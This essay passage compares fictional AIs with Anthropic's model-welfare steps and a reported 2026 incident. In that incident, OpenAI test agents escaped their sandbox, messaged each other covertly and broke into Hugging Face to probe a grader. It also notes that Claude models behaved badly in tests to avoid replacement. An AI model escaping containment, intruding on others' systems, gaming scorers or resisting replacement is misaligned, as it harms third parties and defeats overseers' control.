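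Even if both sides honoured the deal, it would not amount to separation, because the company would still own and run the machine. The bargain is meant to get better work out of it. This is more like Wintermute's arrangement with Case, in which each needs something from the other for the length of a job, except that here the human is the employer.

Anthropic took two steps in 2025 that limit what happens to its models, though neither involves a bargain. In August it gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in its consumer app. The models are supposed to do this only as a last resort, mainly when a user is persistently abusive and attempts to change the subject have failed, and not when someone may be in danger. Anthropic said it was unsure whether Claude has any moral status, and presented the feature as a precaution that takes little effort, in case Claude does.

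A model's ability to end a conversation looks like withdrawal on a very small scale. Golem could also end a session at MIT when its visitors annoyed it. But the user can immediately open a new conversation or edit an earlier message, and the same model will answer. Meanwhile, it is talking to many other people. The company granted the ability and can take it away, so the model can leave a conversation but remains under the company's control.

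In November, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a model could run again if its weights were kept. Anthropic will also interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them. One reason it gave was that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests to avoid being replaced. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users who had grown attached to particular models.

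This is a term of a sort, since the company has said what it will do when a model's service ends. But the company decides when that happens, and the model can't enforce the commitment. A stored model also doesn't think or act, so it fails the test of independence completely. It survives as a recording does, and people decide whether to run it again.

### Agents that broke out to improve their score

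In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment they were supposed to stay in and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, describes about 1,200 agents in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They should have been isolated from one another but had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack.

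Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing mark anyway, rather than making the bid for freedom that a reader of *Neuromancer* might expect. METR concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the automated scorer worked. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

The investigators acknowledge that this was hard to establish. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The transcripts were far too long to read in full, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable. The records also missed a small part of the agents' communication. Their account of the motive is still well supported, because the investigators could read much of the agents' reasoning as well as their messages.

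The agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers to get a pass from a machine that their owners had set up. That motive is very different from the ones in the novels, where Wintermute, for example, breaks the law so that it can stop being what its owners made.
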